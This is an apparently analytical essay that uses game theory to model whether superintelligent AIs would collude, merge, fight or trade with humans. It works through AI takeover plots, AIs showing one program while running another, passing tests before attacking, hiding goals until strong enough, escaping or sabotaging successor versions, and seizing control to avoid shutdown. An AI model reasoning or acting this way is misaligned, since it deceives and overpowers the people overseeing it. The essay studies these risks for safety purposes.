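If the weights are equal, the successor uses each computer for the task that computer does best, and both AIs do much better than they would in a war. But the successor doesn't divide the computers in proportion to the weights. At any *w* above 0.7, it uses every computer for theorems, so the music AI would get nothing and would prefer war. The AIs still have to bargain over the weights, which determine whether both of them prefer the successor to war.

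They also have to make sure that neither cheats while they build the successor. They could build it at a site they both monitor, and each could hand over its resources a little at a time, stopping if the other falls behind. The riskiest moment might be the end, when both original AIs are supposed to shut down and each could gain by staying on.

Dai later argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can. He was partly responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Hanson thought people should care more about whether the robots obeyed the law than about whether they shared human values. But if AIs can merge, they may not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and so may have none that could also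 protect people.

Dai also worries that if merging brings large advantages, AIs that let people shut them down or change how they work may fall behind the others. It would be hard for such an AI to merge with one that didn't accept human control, because people could later change the merged AI.

AI 2027, a fictional forecast from 2025, describes a treaty rather than a full merger. An aligned AI in the United States and a misaligned one in China design a third AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty. Consensus-1 puts the treaty ahead of any later orders or attempts to retrain it. In a variant, AIs in both countries advise their governments to build Consensus-1, and humanity flourishes. The same kind of AI could also enforce a treaty that left humans out.

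Any such successor has to want what its designers intend. The theorem AI's goal may be spread across billions of weights, and the AI may be no better than people at writing that goal down. Ruthenis assumes that superintelligent AIs would solve the alignment problem for themselves. If they couldn't, handing everything to a successor would be as dangerous for them as building superintelligent AI is for humans. Today's AIs can't merge in this way, and AIs might gain the ability only gradually.

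### Is the code on show the code that runs?

FairBot works because programs like it are short and easy to analyse. But a language model's behaviour comes from its weights, and another AI could have all of them and still be unable to prove what the model would do in a war. Critch and colleagues point out that FairBot attacks even a peaceful program if the code is too complex for it to analyse. If two of today's language models each demanded a formal proof of peace, as FairBot does, they would probably both attack.

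Critch and colleagues still expect their results to apply to some AIs that don't use formal logic. They think it is enough that an AI can reason about numbers and computations, derive new beliefs from old ones, and reason about how much effort this takes. Very general reasoners would probably have these abilities. An AI could also hand control of its weapons to a small program that others can read, but it would have to show that it couldn't override the program.

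An AI could also show one program and run another. The theorem AI might show the music AI a copy of FairBot while running a program that always attacks. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this removes the benefit of reading code. If each player can change what its program does without the other noticing, every program equilibrium in which players don't randomise leads to an outcome that was already an equilibrium of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is that both players attack.

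Nobody can fake a valid proof about a program, because others can check every step, but it is much easier to deceive them about which program is running in a distant data centre. Testing an AI helps only if it can't tell a test from a real situation. An AI might keep a truce in a thousand tests, then attack as soon as it recognises a real opportunity. It may also change after an inspection, as it gains new memories or instructions.

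But AIs might not need complete information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues repeated their simulation with programs that had only partial information about which of the eight programs they faced. Each program kept the truce if it was confident enough that it faced a program it would cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removed.

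When programs needed to be at least 80% confident, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual attack. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When programs needed only 50% confidence, the threshold was 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the kind of information. When they needed complete certainty, cooperation required complete transparency.

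These numbers apply only to eight tiny programs, and nobody knows where the threshold would be for neural networks. But if there is a similar threshold, a small leak of information could lead AIs that don't trust each other to collude. That would be a reason to limit what AIs can learn about one another, as Drexler proposes.

### Could humans make such agreements too?

Yudkowsky's argument that AIs would make deals without humans depends on humans being unable to check what AIs will do. But people can check some of what an AI produces without understanding the AI. Duclaux and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to write most of a computer-checked version of their theory, about 159,000 lines long. They didn't have to trust the models, because a program called Lean checks every step of every proof. People could check a superintelligent AI's proof in the same mechanical way, even though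 finding it may have taken enormous intelligence.

People still have to state precisely what they want proved. They might be able to do this for a claim such as "this program never sends data outside the building", but nobody knows how to do it for "this AI will never harm humanity". Ruthenis argues that this keeps humans out of the AIs' treaty, because people can't verify that an AI has their values if they can't specify those values. An AI could give humans the solution, but it might see no reason to share the world with another party, and it could give them a false solution instead.

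Humans can also make their own promises easier to check. For example, anyone can read a government's laws and see whether it has put money aside for a payment. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that each have a firm policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. After inspecting each other's rules, staff and culture, they sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. Their policies then commit them to cooperating, which makes the prediction come true. The document works like the proof in FairBot's case and needs no court to enforce it. An AI could inspect a human institution in this way more easily than humans could inspect the AI.

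A court can change what each side gains by attacking. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes how institutions can support cooperation by adding outside incentives or making conditional promises binding. If a court fined any attacker 3, attacking a peaceful partner would bring 2 instead of 5, and attacking one that also attacked would bring −2 instead of 1. Each AI would then do better by keeping the truce, whatever the other did. But this works only if the court is strong enough to enforce the fine against a superintelligent AI.

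As long as people ran the data centres, they would have an advantage over a rival AI in making deals, because they could check which program was running, keep records of what it did, and release a promised reward only after the AI had done its part. This would work best for narrow deals, such as giving an AI extra computing time for revealing a flaw that engineers can confirm. But an AI could keep every such promise and still harm people in ways that no contract mentioned. A treaty between two AIs could have similar gaps, unless the AIs could describe their own goals much better than people can describe theirs.

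## What do game-theoretic models predict?

AIs that can make binding agreements still have to decide whether to make one, and with whom. Each AI's choice depends on what it expects to gain and what it thinks the others will do. Game theory can model these choices explicitly, but little published work applies it to humans and advanced AIs. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post, observes that researchers now use simulations to study how AIs deal with one another, but have almost no formal models of how those AIs would deal with people. It names Salib and Goldstein as a notable exception.

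Three small models, about informers, coalitions and repeated dealings, illustrate the main points. Their numbers are invented, so the models can show which assumptions change the answer, but not how likely any outcome is.

### Joining a plot or reporting it

Suppose 20 AIs are considering a takeover that will work only if none of them tells humans about it. Officers asked to join a coup face much the same choice. Each AI either joins or informs, without knowing what the others have chosen. If nobody informs, every AI gets a prize worth *s*. If anybody informs, every AI that joined loses *L*. An informer gets a reward *r* whatever the others do.

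Let *q* be an AI's estimate of the chance that nobody else informs. Joining is then worth *qs* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average, which is more than the reward if

*q* > (*r* + *L*)/(*s* + *L*).

If the prize is 10, the loss 10 and the reward 2, joining is better only when *q* is above 12/20, or 60%. An AI with one fellow plotter has to be more than 60% sure the other will join. With 19 fellow plotters who decide independently, it has to be about 97% sure of each one, because 0.9735 to the 19th power is about 0.6.

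| Number of AIs | Trust needed in each other AI if the prize is 10 | Trust needed if the prize is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1% |
| 5 | 88% | 33% |
| 20 | 97% | 79% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 96% |

The first column of percentages supports the hope that having more AIs will make them wary of each other, but the second supports it less. The AIs in Yudkowsky's hypothetical are weighing a share of the universe against whatever humans offer for honest checking. A prize that large can make it worthwhile for an AI to trust partners it has real doubts about.

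The figures also assume that the AIs decide independently. If the other 19 are copies that always decide alike, an AI has only one decision to predict, and 60% confidence is enough however many copies there are. If it is a copy too, and reasons that they will all make the same choice, it may need no trust at all, because each gets 10 if they all join and 2 if they all inform.

This game has two equilibria, one in which every AI joins and one in which every AI informs. If the other 19 AIs all join, an AI gets 10 by joining and 2 by informing, so it joins. If at least one of the others informs, the AI gets −10 by joining and 2 by informing, so it informs. A mixture of joiners and informers isn't an equilibrium, because each joiner would do better by informing.

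Humans could remove the first equilibrium, in which nobody informs, by offering a reward for informing that is larger than the prize. Informing would then be each plotter's best choice whatever the others did. If the prize is 10, a reward of 11 is enough, but if the prize includes everything humans own, they may have nothing more valuable to offer. Harsher punishment would not remove this equilibrium, because plotters are punished only if somebody informs.

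An AI must also believe it will get the reward for informing. Suppose it expects humans to give the reward only half the time and otherwise to retrain it, an outcome it values at −10. Informing is then worth −4 on average, and joining becomes better once *q* passes 30%. With 20 independent AIs, the trust it needs in each of the others falls from 97% to 94%.

The model leaves out the option of neither joining the plot nor informing on it. An AI that distrusted both the plotters and the reward might prefer this, and humans would then learn nothing from it. In a real plot, the AI that started it could also choose whom to approach and in what order, and might not need everyone. AIs that could read one another's programs might be almost certain that none of them would inform, in which case the number of plotters would hardly matter. However, a takeover might also fail without an informer. If this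 one failed half the time even when no AI informed, a prize of 10 and a loss of 10 would average out at 0, and no AI would give up a reliable reward of 2 for it.

### Which equilibrium would they end up in?

Economists can choose between two equilibria like these by using a global game, in which the players are slightly unsure about some fact that affects all of them and each has its own imperfect evidence about it. Carlsson and van Damme introduced global games in 1993, and the standard application is to revolts. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses them to study coups.

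In this model, a large population decides whether to rise against a regime. The regime's strength is the share of people needed to overthrow it. A person who joins the revolt gains *b* if it succeeds and loses *k* if it fails, while a person who stays at home neither gains nor loses. If everyone knew the regime's strength was one half, there would be two equilibria, as in the informer game. But each person has only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of that strength.

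Uncertainty about the regime's strength leads people to a single cut-off. Those whose estimate of its strength is below the cut-off join the revolt, and everyone else stays home. Some people have evidence that the regime is about to collapse by itself, so they join regardless of what others do. People with slightly less encouraging evidence know that such people probably exist and will join, so they join too, and so on. The same reasoning works in the other direction, starting with people who stay home because they think the regime is unbeatable, and the two chains meet at the cut-off.

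A person exactly at the cut-off can't tell whether other people's evidence is more or less encouraging than their own, so any turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely. If overthrowing the regime takes a share θ of the population, the chance of a large enough turnout is 1 − θ. Joining is worth it if the expected gain, (1 − θ)*b*, is more than the expected loss, θ*k*. When the private estimates are very accurate, the regime therefore falls if θ is below *b*/(*b* + *k*). This threshold is half the population if the gain equals the loss, and 90% if the gain is nine times the loss.

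The same rule applies to the 20 AIs if each is slightly unsure how large the prize is. An AI at the cut-off thinks the number of others who will join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 19, so it sees a one in 20, or 5%, chance that all of them will. A prize of 10 requires a 60% chance, so the AI informs. A prize of 1,000 requires only about 1.2%, so it joins. The AIs switch from informing to joining at a prize of 230. With 100 AIs, the switch comes at 1,190, so they would inform even at a prize of 1,000.

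Under this rule, adding AIs helps deter plots, but the prize needed to outweigh the extra risk grows only roughly in proportion to the number of AIs. So having five times as many AIs will not deter a plot whose prize is a thousand times larger.

*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) adds partisans who attack the regime whatever their evidence suggests. Everyone else then becomes more willing to attack, because success is more likely. If attacking costs half of what success is worth, a regime facing no partisans falls when its strength is below 0.5. If 20% of the population are partisans, it falls below 0.6. By the same algebra, if 20% would never attack, it falls only below 0.4. A few aligned AIs that would never join an attack could therefore discourage the others from attacking, without having to fight them.

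In the informer game, a single AI that was certain to inform would end the plot, provided the others knew it was among them but not which one it was. If they could identify it, they would leave it out of the plot.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova also let the regime and an opposition leader spend money on misleading messages. A regime at the tipping point spends nothing, because it gains nothing there by looking stronger, while the opposition leader does spend. The citizens in the model take every message at face value, which superintelligent AIs would be unlikely to do, so the result is weak evidence that humans couldn't bluff their way out of trouble at the last minute.

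There are two good reasons not to rely heavily on the cut-off rule. Baker and colleagues point out that it requires private evidence that is accurate compared with what everybody already knows. Twenty copies of one model that read the same logs would have little private evidence, so there would again be two equilibria and no way to tell which would occur. Baker and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which people's behaviour gave the theory only limited support. A simpler theory, in which each person thinks just a step or two ahead, often fitted better. Superintelligent AIs might reason more like the theory's ideal players, but this can't be tested yet because no such AIs exist.

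Baker and colleagues separate whether people want a coup from whether one would succeed. Coup attempts have become rarer, but the share that succeed has stayed fairly steady. That might be because regimes are stronger, because people have less to gain from a coup, or because they are better or worse informed than they used to be. Ten years without an AI takeover attempt would be at least as hard to interpret, since neither AIs that are content with human control nor AIs that are waiting for a better chance would have challenged it.

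### Two AIs, humans and one world to divide

The informer game assumes that the AIs would all be on the same side if they trusted each other. But the theorem AI and the music AI also have to decide whether to ally with each other or with humans. Cooperative game theory models such choices by starting from what each group of players could secure by acting together, leaving aside the order of moves.

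| Group | What it can secure |
|---|---|
| Any one party alone | 0 |
| The two AIs | 1 |
| One AI and humans | *h* |
| All three | 1 |

Here 1 represents everything there is, and *h* is between 0 and 1. A low *h* means humans would be of little use as allies, or that their side would win only after a ruinous war.

The core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on. A division is outside the core if some group could break away and give each of its own members more. Working out the core of this game takes three steps:

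1. The two AIs can secure 1 between them, so they will reject any division that gives them less than 1 in total. This leaves humans with 0.
2. If either AI gets less than *h*, humans can offer to join it. The pair can secure *h*, which is enough to give the AI more than it had and leave something for humans. So in the core each AI gets at least *h*.
3. The two AIs' shares add up to 1. They can both be at least *h* only if *h* is no more than one half.

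If *h* is 0.4, for example, the AIs can split the world in any proportion between 40:60 and 60:40. All of these divisions are stable and leave humans with nothing. Yudkowsky considers this outcome obvious.

When *h* is above one half, the core is empty, meaning that for any agreement the parties reach, some pair of them can do better. With *h* at 0.8, the bargaining could cycle as follows.

| Who makes the new deal | Theorem AI | Music AI | Humans |
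|---|---|---|---|
| The two AIs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Theorem AI and humans | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The two AIs | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Music AI and humans | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The two AIs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each new deal benefits both parties to it, but after four changes of alliance the players are back where they started. Humans do well in some rounds and lose everything in others. Their outcome depends on when the bargaining stops and whether a player who loses a round survives to make another offer.

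The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is the average amount a party adds when it joins a group. The three parties join one at a time, and the average covers every possible order.

Humans add *h* if they arrive second, when one AI is already there. They add nothing if they arrive first, or if they arrive last, because the two AIs then already have everything. Humans have a one in three chance of arriving second, so their Shapley value is *h*/3, or about 0.13 when *h* is 0.4 and 0.27 when it is 0.8. The AIs share the rest equally.

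When *h* is 0.4, the core gives humans nothing and the Shapley value gives them 0.13. The Shapley value measures their leverage, averaged over every way an alliance might form. The two AIs could break away and divide that 0.13 between themselves, so humans would get it only if something held the AIs to the bargain.

In the earlier example, two AIs each control 45% of resources and humans control 10%. Any two parties can defeat the third and take everything, so *h* is 1. The Shapley value gives humans a third of the resources, far more than the tenth they own, but even here no division is stable.

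Humans do better if they can add something that the AIs can't produce alone. Suppose all three parties together can produce 1.1. The AIs still insist on a total of 1, which now leaves 0.1. With *h* at 0.4, the core includes divisions that give humans any amount from 0 to 0.1. Humans can't get more than that, because the AIs would then do better without them. In any stable agreement, humans get at most what they add to the total the AIs could get by themselves, so it matters whether people will have anything to sell.

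This simple model treats the world as a single resource that all the parties value in the same way, although an AI that hated its rival's goal would value a shared victory much less. It also treats humans as one player that can accept an offer immediately, and it assumes that allies keep their promises after they win, which neither humans nor the AIs could count on.

### Collusion that has to last

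Some collusion consists of many small acts rather than one big one. Two AIs might approve each other's bad work for years, or several might keep prices high, as pricing algorithms have learned to do in experiments. An AI can cheat at any step, but its partners can punish it at later ones.

Suppose ten AIs sell the same product for ten different companies. If they all keep the price high, they make a total profit of 100 a day, or 10 each. A seller that cuts its price slightly takes almost all of the 100 for one day. The others notice, and from the next day on everyone sells at cost and earns nothing.

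Let δ be what a profit of 1 tomorrow is worth today. A seller that keeps colluding earns 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 100. Collusion is worth keeping up if 10/(1 − δ) is at least 100, so δ has to be at least 0.9. With *n* sellers, each gets 1/*n* of the profit, and the same calculation gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers need a patience of 0.5 to collude, while 20 need 0.95 and 100 need 0.99. As in the informer game, collusion gets harder as the number of players grows. Selling at cost from the start is also an equilibrium at any level of patience, so patient sellers can collude but won't necessarily do so.

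Patience here depends partly on the chance that the arrangement will still exist tomorrow. If owners have a 10% chance each day of replacing an AI with one that doesn't know about the arrangement, its δ can't be above 0.9, and a group of more than ten such AIs can't keep the price up. Regular replacement would therefore make the arrangement harder to sustain, as would Drexler's proposal to let each AI make only a single decision. Replacement would be less effective if the new AI had the same goals as the old one and could read its notes.

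Sellers can collude in larger groups when they detect and punish cheating sooner. Suppose a profit a year from now is worth 0.9 of the same profit today. If sellers set prices once a year, at most ten of them can collude. If they set prices every day, the discount factor δ is about 0.9997 and more than 3,400 can collude, because a cheat gets only one day of extra profit before the punishment starts. AIs that watched each other's prices by the second could collude in even larger groups. But if a cheat can hide its price cut for a year, the limit goes back to ten. The limit depends on how much future profits lose value before the others find out, so anything that lets an AI help customers discreetly makes collusion harder.

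This model assumes equal sellers, steady demand and no newcomers. One honest newcomer that could supply the whole market would end the collusion, however patient the other sellers were.

The model of price collusion also assumes that nobody knows when the selling will end. If the sellers knew the last day, they would all cut prices on that day, since they would have no later profit to lose. They would then have no reason to keep prices up the day before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier day, so the collusion would never start. A takeover could have such a last day, because the AIs stop needing each other's silence once humans have lost. This suggests that repetition supports petty, long-running collusion better than it supports a plot to divide the world. However, the AIs would still have to live with each other afterwards, and if they expected to go on trading or fighting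 for centuries, the takeover would not be the last day.

### One AI's decision to fight

The models so far take for granted that the AIs have some use for a takeover. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when a single misaligned AI would. The AI earns a reward of 1 at each step of time for as long as it runs. It values the next step's reward at γ times the present one. If it cooperates, humans shut it down at each step with probability *p*. If it seizes control, it pays a cost *C* once and never faces shutdown again. The values of its two options are

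cooperating: 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

seizing control: γ/(1 − γ) − *C*.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward to the AI, and seizing control is worth 99 minus whatever it loses by fighting. The AI fights if it would lose less than about 49 steps of reward. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9, fights only if it would lose less than 3.7 steps of reward, even though its risk of shutdown is higher, at 10% per step.

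Saklakov makes the strong assumption that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt instead leaves the AI with nothing, and fighting has no other downside, the patient AI should fight only if its chance of success is above the figure in the last column.

| Risk of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

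If the AI faces a 10% risk of shutdown, it will attempt a takeover even if it will probably fail. If humans shut AIs down more often because they fear them, they may make the remaining AIs more dangerous.

Saklakov then argues that peace is unstable whenever an AI would lose nothing by fighting, because humans who know this will shut it down first. If the AI would be worse off fighting, a peaceful equilibrium can exist. The argument is informal and uses payoffs such as "high" and "low" instead of numbers. It also requires each side to know the other's incentives, but Saklakov later explains that calculating an advanced AI's incentives may be too hard for any computer. Humans who couldn't calculate them might shut down a peaceful AI or trust a hostile one.

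Saklakov conjectures that among several AIs, even one that would lose nothing by seizing power could set off a conflict that draws in the others. The paper leaves the proof, and any use of coalition theory, to future work. It cites Salib and Goldstein on conflict among many parties, but their model has only two players because they treat all AIs as a single player. They do so partly because the first AI of human ability might leave little room for others, and its copies might act as one decision-maker.

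Saklakov's formulas show why the conjecture is hard to settle. Suppose the patient AI with a 1% risk of shutdown also faces a rival that has a 1% chance at each step of taking over the world and leaving the first AI with nothing. Cooperating is now worth about 34 to the first AI instead of 50, so it will give up as much as 65 to fight, compared with 49 before. A rival that might strike first makes it more aggressive, as Saklakov expects.

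Now suppose the rival never attacks but would help humans resist, and that this cuts our AI's chance of success to 40%. Fighting is worth about 40 before subtracting any damage from the conflict, less than the 50 from cooperating, so our AI cooperates. If the rival might both attack and help humans resist, fighting is worth 40 but cooperating is worth only 34, so our AI fights unless the damage is 6 or more. The hopeful view of multiple AIs depends on rivals that would help block a takeover but wouldn't attempt one, and misaligned AIs seem unlikely to be so restrained.

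### Promises that an AI could believe

In all of these models, humans would be safer if they could make offers that AIs believed. An AI has more reason to inform on other AIs if it trusts that it will be rewarded, and more reason to cooperate with humans if it trusts their promise not to shut it down. But the AI knows that humans may later want to break that promise.

The obvious promise for humans to make to an AI is a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein model it with the payoffs of the truce game, multiplied by a thousand. Suppose this right lets humans put an AI to work for them on terms that give it 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI obeys because attacking while humans exploit it would bring it only 1,000. Humans are content with the arrangement because leaving the AI alone would bring them only 3,000.

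This peace is fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so the total to divide must be more than 4,000. If a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both sides. The promise is also hard to believe, because everything the AI gains from the right comes out of what humans would otherwise get. And if humans expect AIs to grow stronger, they have a reason to break the promise and attack while they still can.

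Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer rights that let AIs trade, because courts can enforce a small contract, such as one to supply a vaccine in return for computing time. In their example, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side's total gain passes 5,000, so both sides do better by keeping their word. Salib and Goldstein would also let AIs own property and sue for damage, since otherwise people could take an AI's earnings or threaten to destroy it.

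That calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that allowing for it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only of a very patient AI. If each trade is worth 0.999 times the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000, so no number of trades will reach 5,000. For the total to exceed 5,000, the factor has to be above 0.9994. An AI that saw more than about one chance in 1,667 of being shut down between one trade and the next would do better to attack. With larger trades, worth 300 each, it could tolerate a risk of almost 6%. The payoffs are only schematic, but whatever the numbers, trade keeps the peace only if the AI expects to survive long enough to benefit from it.

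Even with patient players, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, as in any assurance game. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to demand them. Humans could take all the value of a weak AI's work, so they give something up by sharing it, which makes their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

If there were several AIs, they could still trade with one another after removing humans, so they would lose only the trade that humans had provided. This is the same limit as in the coalition game, where humans get at most what they add.

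People may still contribute something even if AIs become better at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer still saves $200 by hiring the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. A very capable AI's time would be even more valuable, so it might leave some work to people. This stops being true if the energy or land that people use would be worth more to the AI than their work.

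Humans can also make attacking less attractive to an AI. Salib and Goldstein point out that an off-switch doesn't have to work every time to be a deterrent. They also mention a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. But they accept that none of this would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with negligible losses. The right to trade might even help an AI reach that point by making it rich. They would therefore attach duties to the AI's rights, such as not buying weapons or political influence and not improving itself without human oversight.

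Rewards and penalties also have to reach the right AI. To make this easier, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs. It could hold money and computing power, and the law would recognise its actions only if they carried its own digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals, because others might waste the company's assets or break the law in its name. Companies that chose badly would tend to run out of money. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect, each surviving company would come to behave like a single agent with fairly consistent goals and something to lose.

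Such a company would give an informer somewhere to keep its reward and would increase a plotter's losses. But it might not stop fraud, because an AI could start a copy of itself under another company's name, have the copy prepare a crime, and then report the copy to collect the reward. Before paying, humans would have to find out whether the informer and the plotter were separate agents.

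## Would humans be safe if the AIs competed or fought?

Suppose the theorem AI and the music AI never agree to act against humans, because neither trusts the other. It doesn't follow that humans would be safe, though people often conclude this. A fight between the AIs could harm people, just as two warring armies can destroy the village between them. Even if the AIs never fight, how people fare depends on what the AIs want from them.

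Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein generally prefer many AIs to one, but not if the AIs would be persistently at war, because humanity could become a "civilian casualty". In their example, a single AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If warring AIs had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below 10% after about 230 years. At 5% a year, it would fall below 10% after 45 years.

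### Why would superintelligent AIs fight?

War destroys part of what both sides want, so some peaceful split would usually be better for both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why rational states sometimes fail to agree on one. In his example, two sides can divide $100 or fight a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning it all. War is worth $30 on average to each side, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

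One reason they might fight anyway is private information. If each side is certain it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. With these costs, a deal is still possible if each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, but not if each thinks it has an 80% chance.

The two sides could compare their evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. Proving a strength honestly can also mean losing it. Suppose the theorem AI has found a software flaw that would let it shut down the music AI's data centres. To prove this, it would have to reveal the flaw, and the music AI would then repair it.

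Fearon argues that perfectly rational parties with the same information would agree on their chances of winning a war. Superintelligent AIs might therefore avoid wars caused by national pride or poor reasoning, but they would still have secrets.

A second reason for war is that one side can't commit to a deal. Suppose new chips will raise the music AI's chance of winning a war from 50% to 90% next year. It would then expect $70 from war, so it would never leave the theorem AI more than $30. The theorem AI can already expect $30 by attacking today, so it gains nothing by waiting. The music AI would promise it $35 next year to prevent the attack, but the theorem AI knows that the music AI would do better by breaking the promise once it had the chips.

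This problem could be especially serious for AIs, because a single improvement might change the balance of power within weeks. AIs might also have better solutions, such as reading each other's code or building a third AI to enforce a treaty, but those solutions would make it easier for them to divide the world without humans. If AIs trust each other too little to collude, they may also trust each other too little to stay at peace. Keeping a truce from day to day may take less trust than a joint takeover, so there could be a range of trust in which humans are safe, but nobody knows how wide it is.

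The third reason is that some prizes can't be divided. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this reason weaker, because one side can usually pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem, which makes sense because the loser of a lottery can still start a war.

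AIs could divide computers, energy and even galaxies among themselves, but decisive power would be harder to divide if whichever AI struck first could permanently disable the other.

All three explanations assume rational parties, which AIs may not be. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that bargaining is a separate skill, so an AI could be very good at most things and still bargain badly. Two AIs might disagree about what is fair, or each might commit to a demand that the other can't accept. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says AIs could also prevent wars by finding compromises and monitoring agreements. But it adds that they might still fight among themselves, just as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight each other.

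People might also start a war before the AIs do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasons to states that are racing to build advanced AI, and argues that commitment problems are the more important of them. A state that expects its rival to build advanced AI first is in the same position as the theorem AI.

### How bystanders would suffer

AIs at war would have good reason to attack each other's data centres and power stations. The same power stations supply hospitals and water pumps. An AI that depended on human engineers would have a reason to protect them, but that dependence would also make them targets in a war. A rival might release a disease to disable or kill them, and the disease could spread to everyone else.

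A war could also help humans by weakening both AIs. AIs need electricity to run, but people lived without it for most of history. Today, though, the world has over eight billion people, and it could not feed nearly that many without electricity and transport.

If one AI wins, the result is a single-AI world, and humans can no longer play the AIs off against each other. But the war might have no winner. In strategy games with several players, the others tend to gang up on whoever is ahead, and often two evenly matched alliances form and fight until the end. Among AIs, this would prevent any one of them from taking over, as optimists expect, but humans would have to live through a very long war. AIs might have more reason to make peace than players do, because a player only has to beat the others, while an AI whose goal is to prove theorems can prove fewer of them each time the war destroys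 a computer.

### Could rivalry give humans a warning?

If a misaligned AI hides its goals and quietly gathers strength for years, as many stories about AI takeover assume it can, it may gain a new rival each time a company releases an AI with other goals. Waiting makes it better at defeating humans, but also leaves it with more AIs to defeat afterwards.

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of defeating humans today. If it succeeds, all the AIs that exist by then fight for control, and each is equally likely to win. At first there is only one AI. The table shows the AI's chance of defeating humans and then winning this fight.

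| Years it waits | Its strength doubles each year, the number of AIs grows by half | Its strength grows by half each year, the number of AIs doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.06% |

The AI in the middle column should hide for seven years and then attack, when it is almost certain to defeat humans. The AI in the right-hand column should attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail, because its chances only get worse with time. If most AIs were like the second one, people would see a series of clumsy failed attacks long before a serious one.

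Software updates could have the same effect. If a company plans to replace an AI with a version that has slightly different goals, the old version knows when its rival will arrive. It might try to escape or to sabotage the new version, and people might notice. AIs might also report one another, both to win people's trust and to get rid of competitors.

This argument is weakest for the most dangerous AIs, because those that improve quickly can wait. Several slower AIs could pool their knowledge and improve quickly together. An AI could also limit the number of rivals by secretly sabotaging new projects, or by tricking a rival into a moderately destructive attack so that frightened people stopped building new AIs. An AI that attacked with a 1% chance of success would also lose any hope of a lawful income.

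A failed attack could still kill many people, and it would help the survivors only if they learned from it. If developers just removed the clumsy AIs and carried on, the remaining AIs would be the ones that hid their intentions well.

### An AI that stops short of taking everything

AIs can be rivals without going to war. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) considers a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people and wants as many paperclips as possible. To make them, it needs zinc, which people own. If a government can punish theft, and people lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then considers scenarios in which humanity's position is progressively worse.

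Suppose first that no government can punish the AI, but other AIs of equal strength control neighbouring regions. If the local AI takes everything, people move much of their zinc production to a region where the AI takes less. The local AI can instead take a moderate amount each year, so that people stay. Thompson finds that it holds back if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *S* is what it gets by taking everything once, *s* is what it gets each year after people leave, *T* is what it gets each year by holding back, and δ is what a gain of 1 next year is worth to it today.

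If *S* is 100, *s* is 20 and *T* is 60, the AI holds back when δ is at least 0.5.

| Value of 1 next year (δ) | Taking everything is worth | Holding back is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 280 | 600 |

If people can't leave, because there is only one AI or the AIs have agreed not to take in each other's runaways, the same formula applies, but *s* is low for a different reason. People who lose everything have little reason to go on producing, so a patient AI taxes them as a sensible dictator would, to keep the country productive. Thompson expects AIs to be very patient, because they can make backups and don't die of old age.

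In the bleakest version, the AI will deal with people only once and has no interest in their future, but it still can't steal zinc they haven't produced yet. If they produce only enough for themselves, stealing it isn't worth the AI's effort, so the AI may pay them in advance to produce more. It will pay if β*E* is at least *I*, where *E* is the value of the trade, *I* is the value of spending its time on something else, and β is the value to the AI, when it pays, of a gain of 1 on delivery. If *E* is 10 and *I* is 8, β must be at least 0.8. Thompson takes this idea from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

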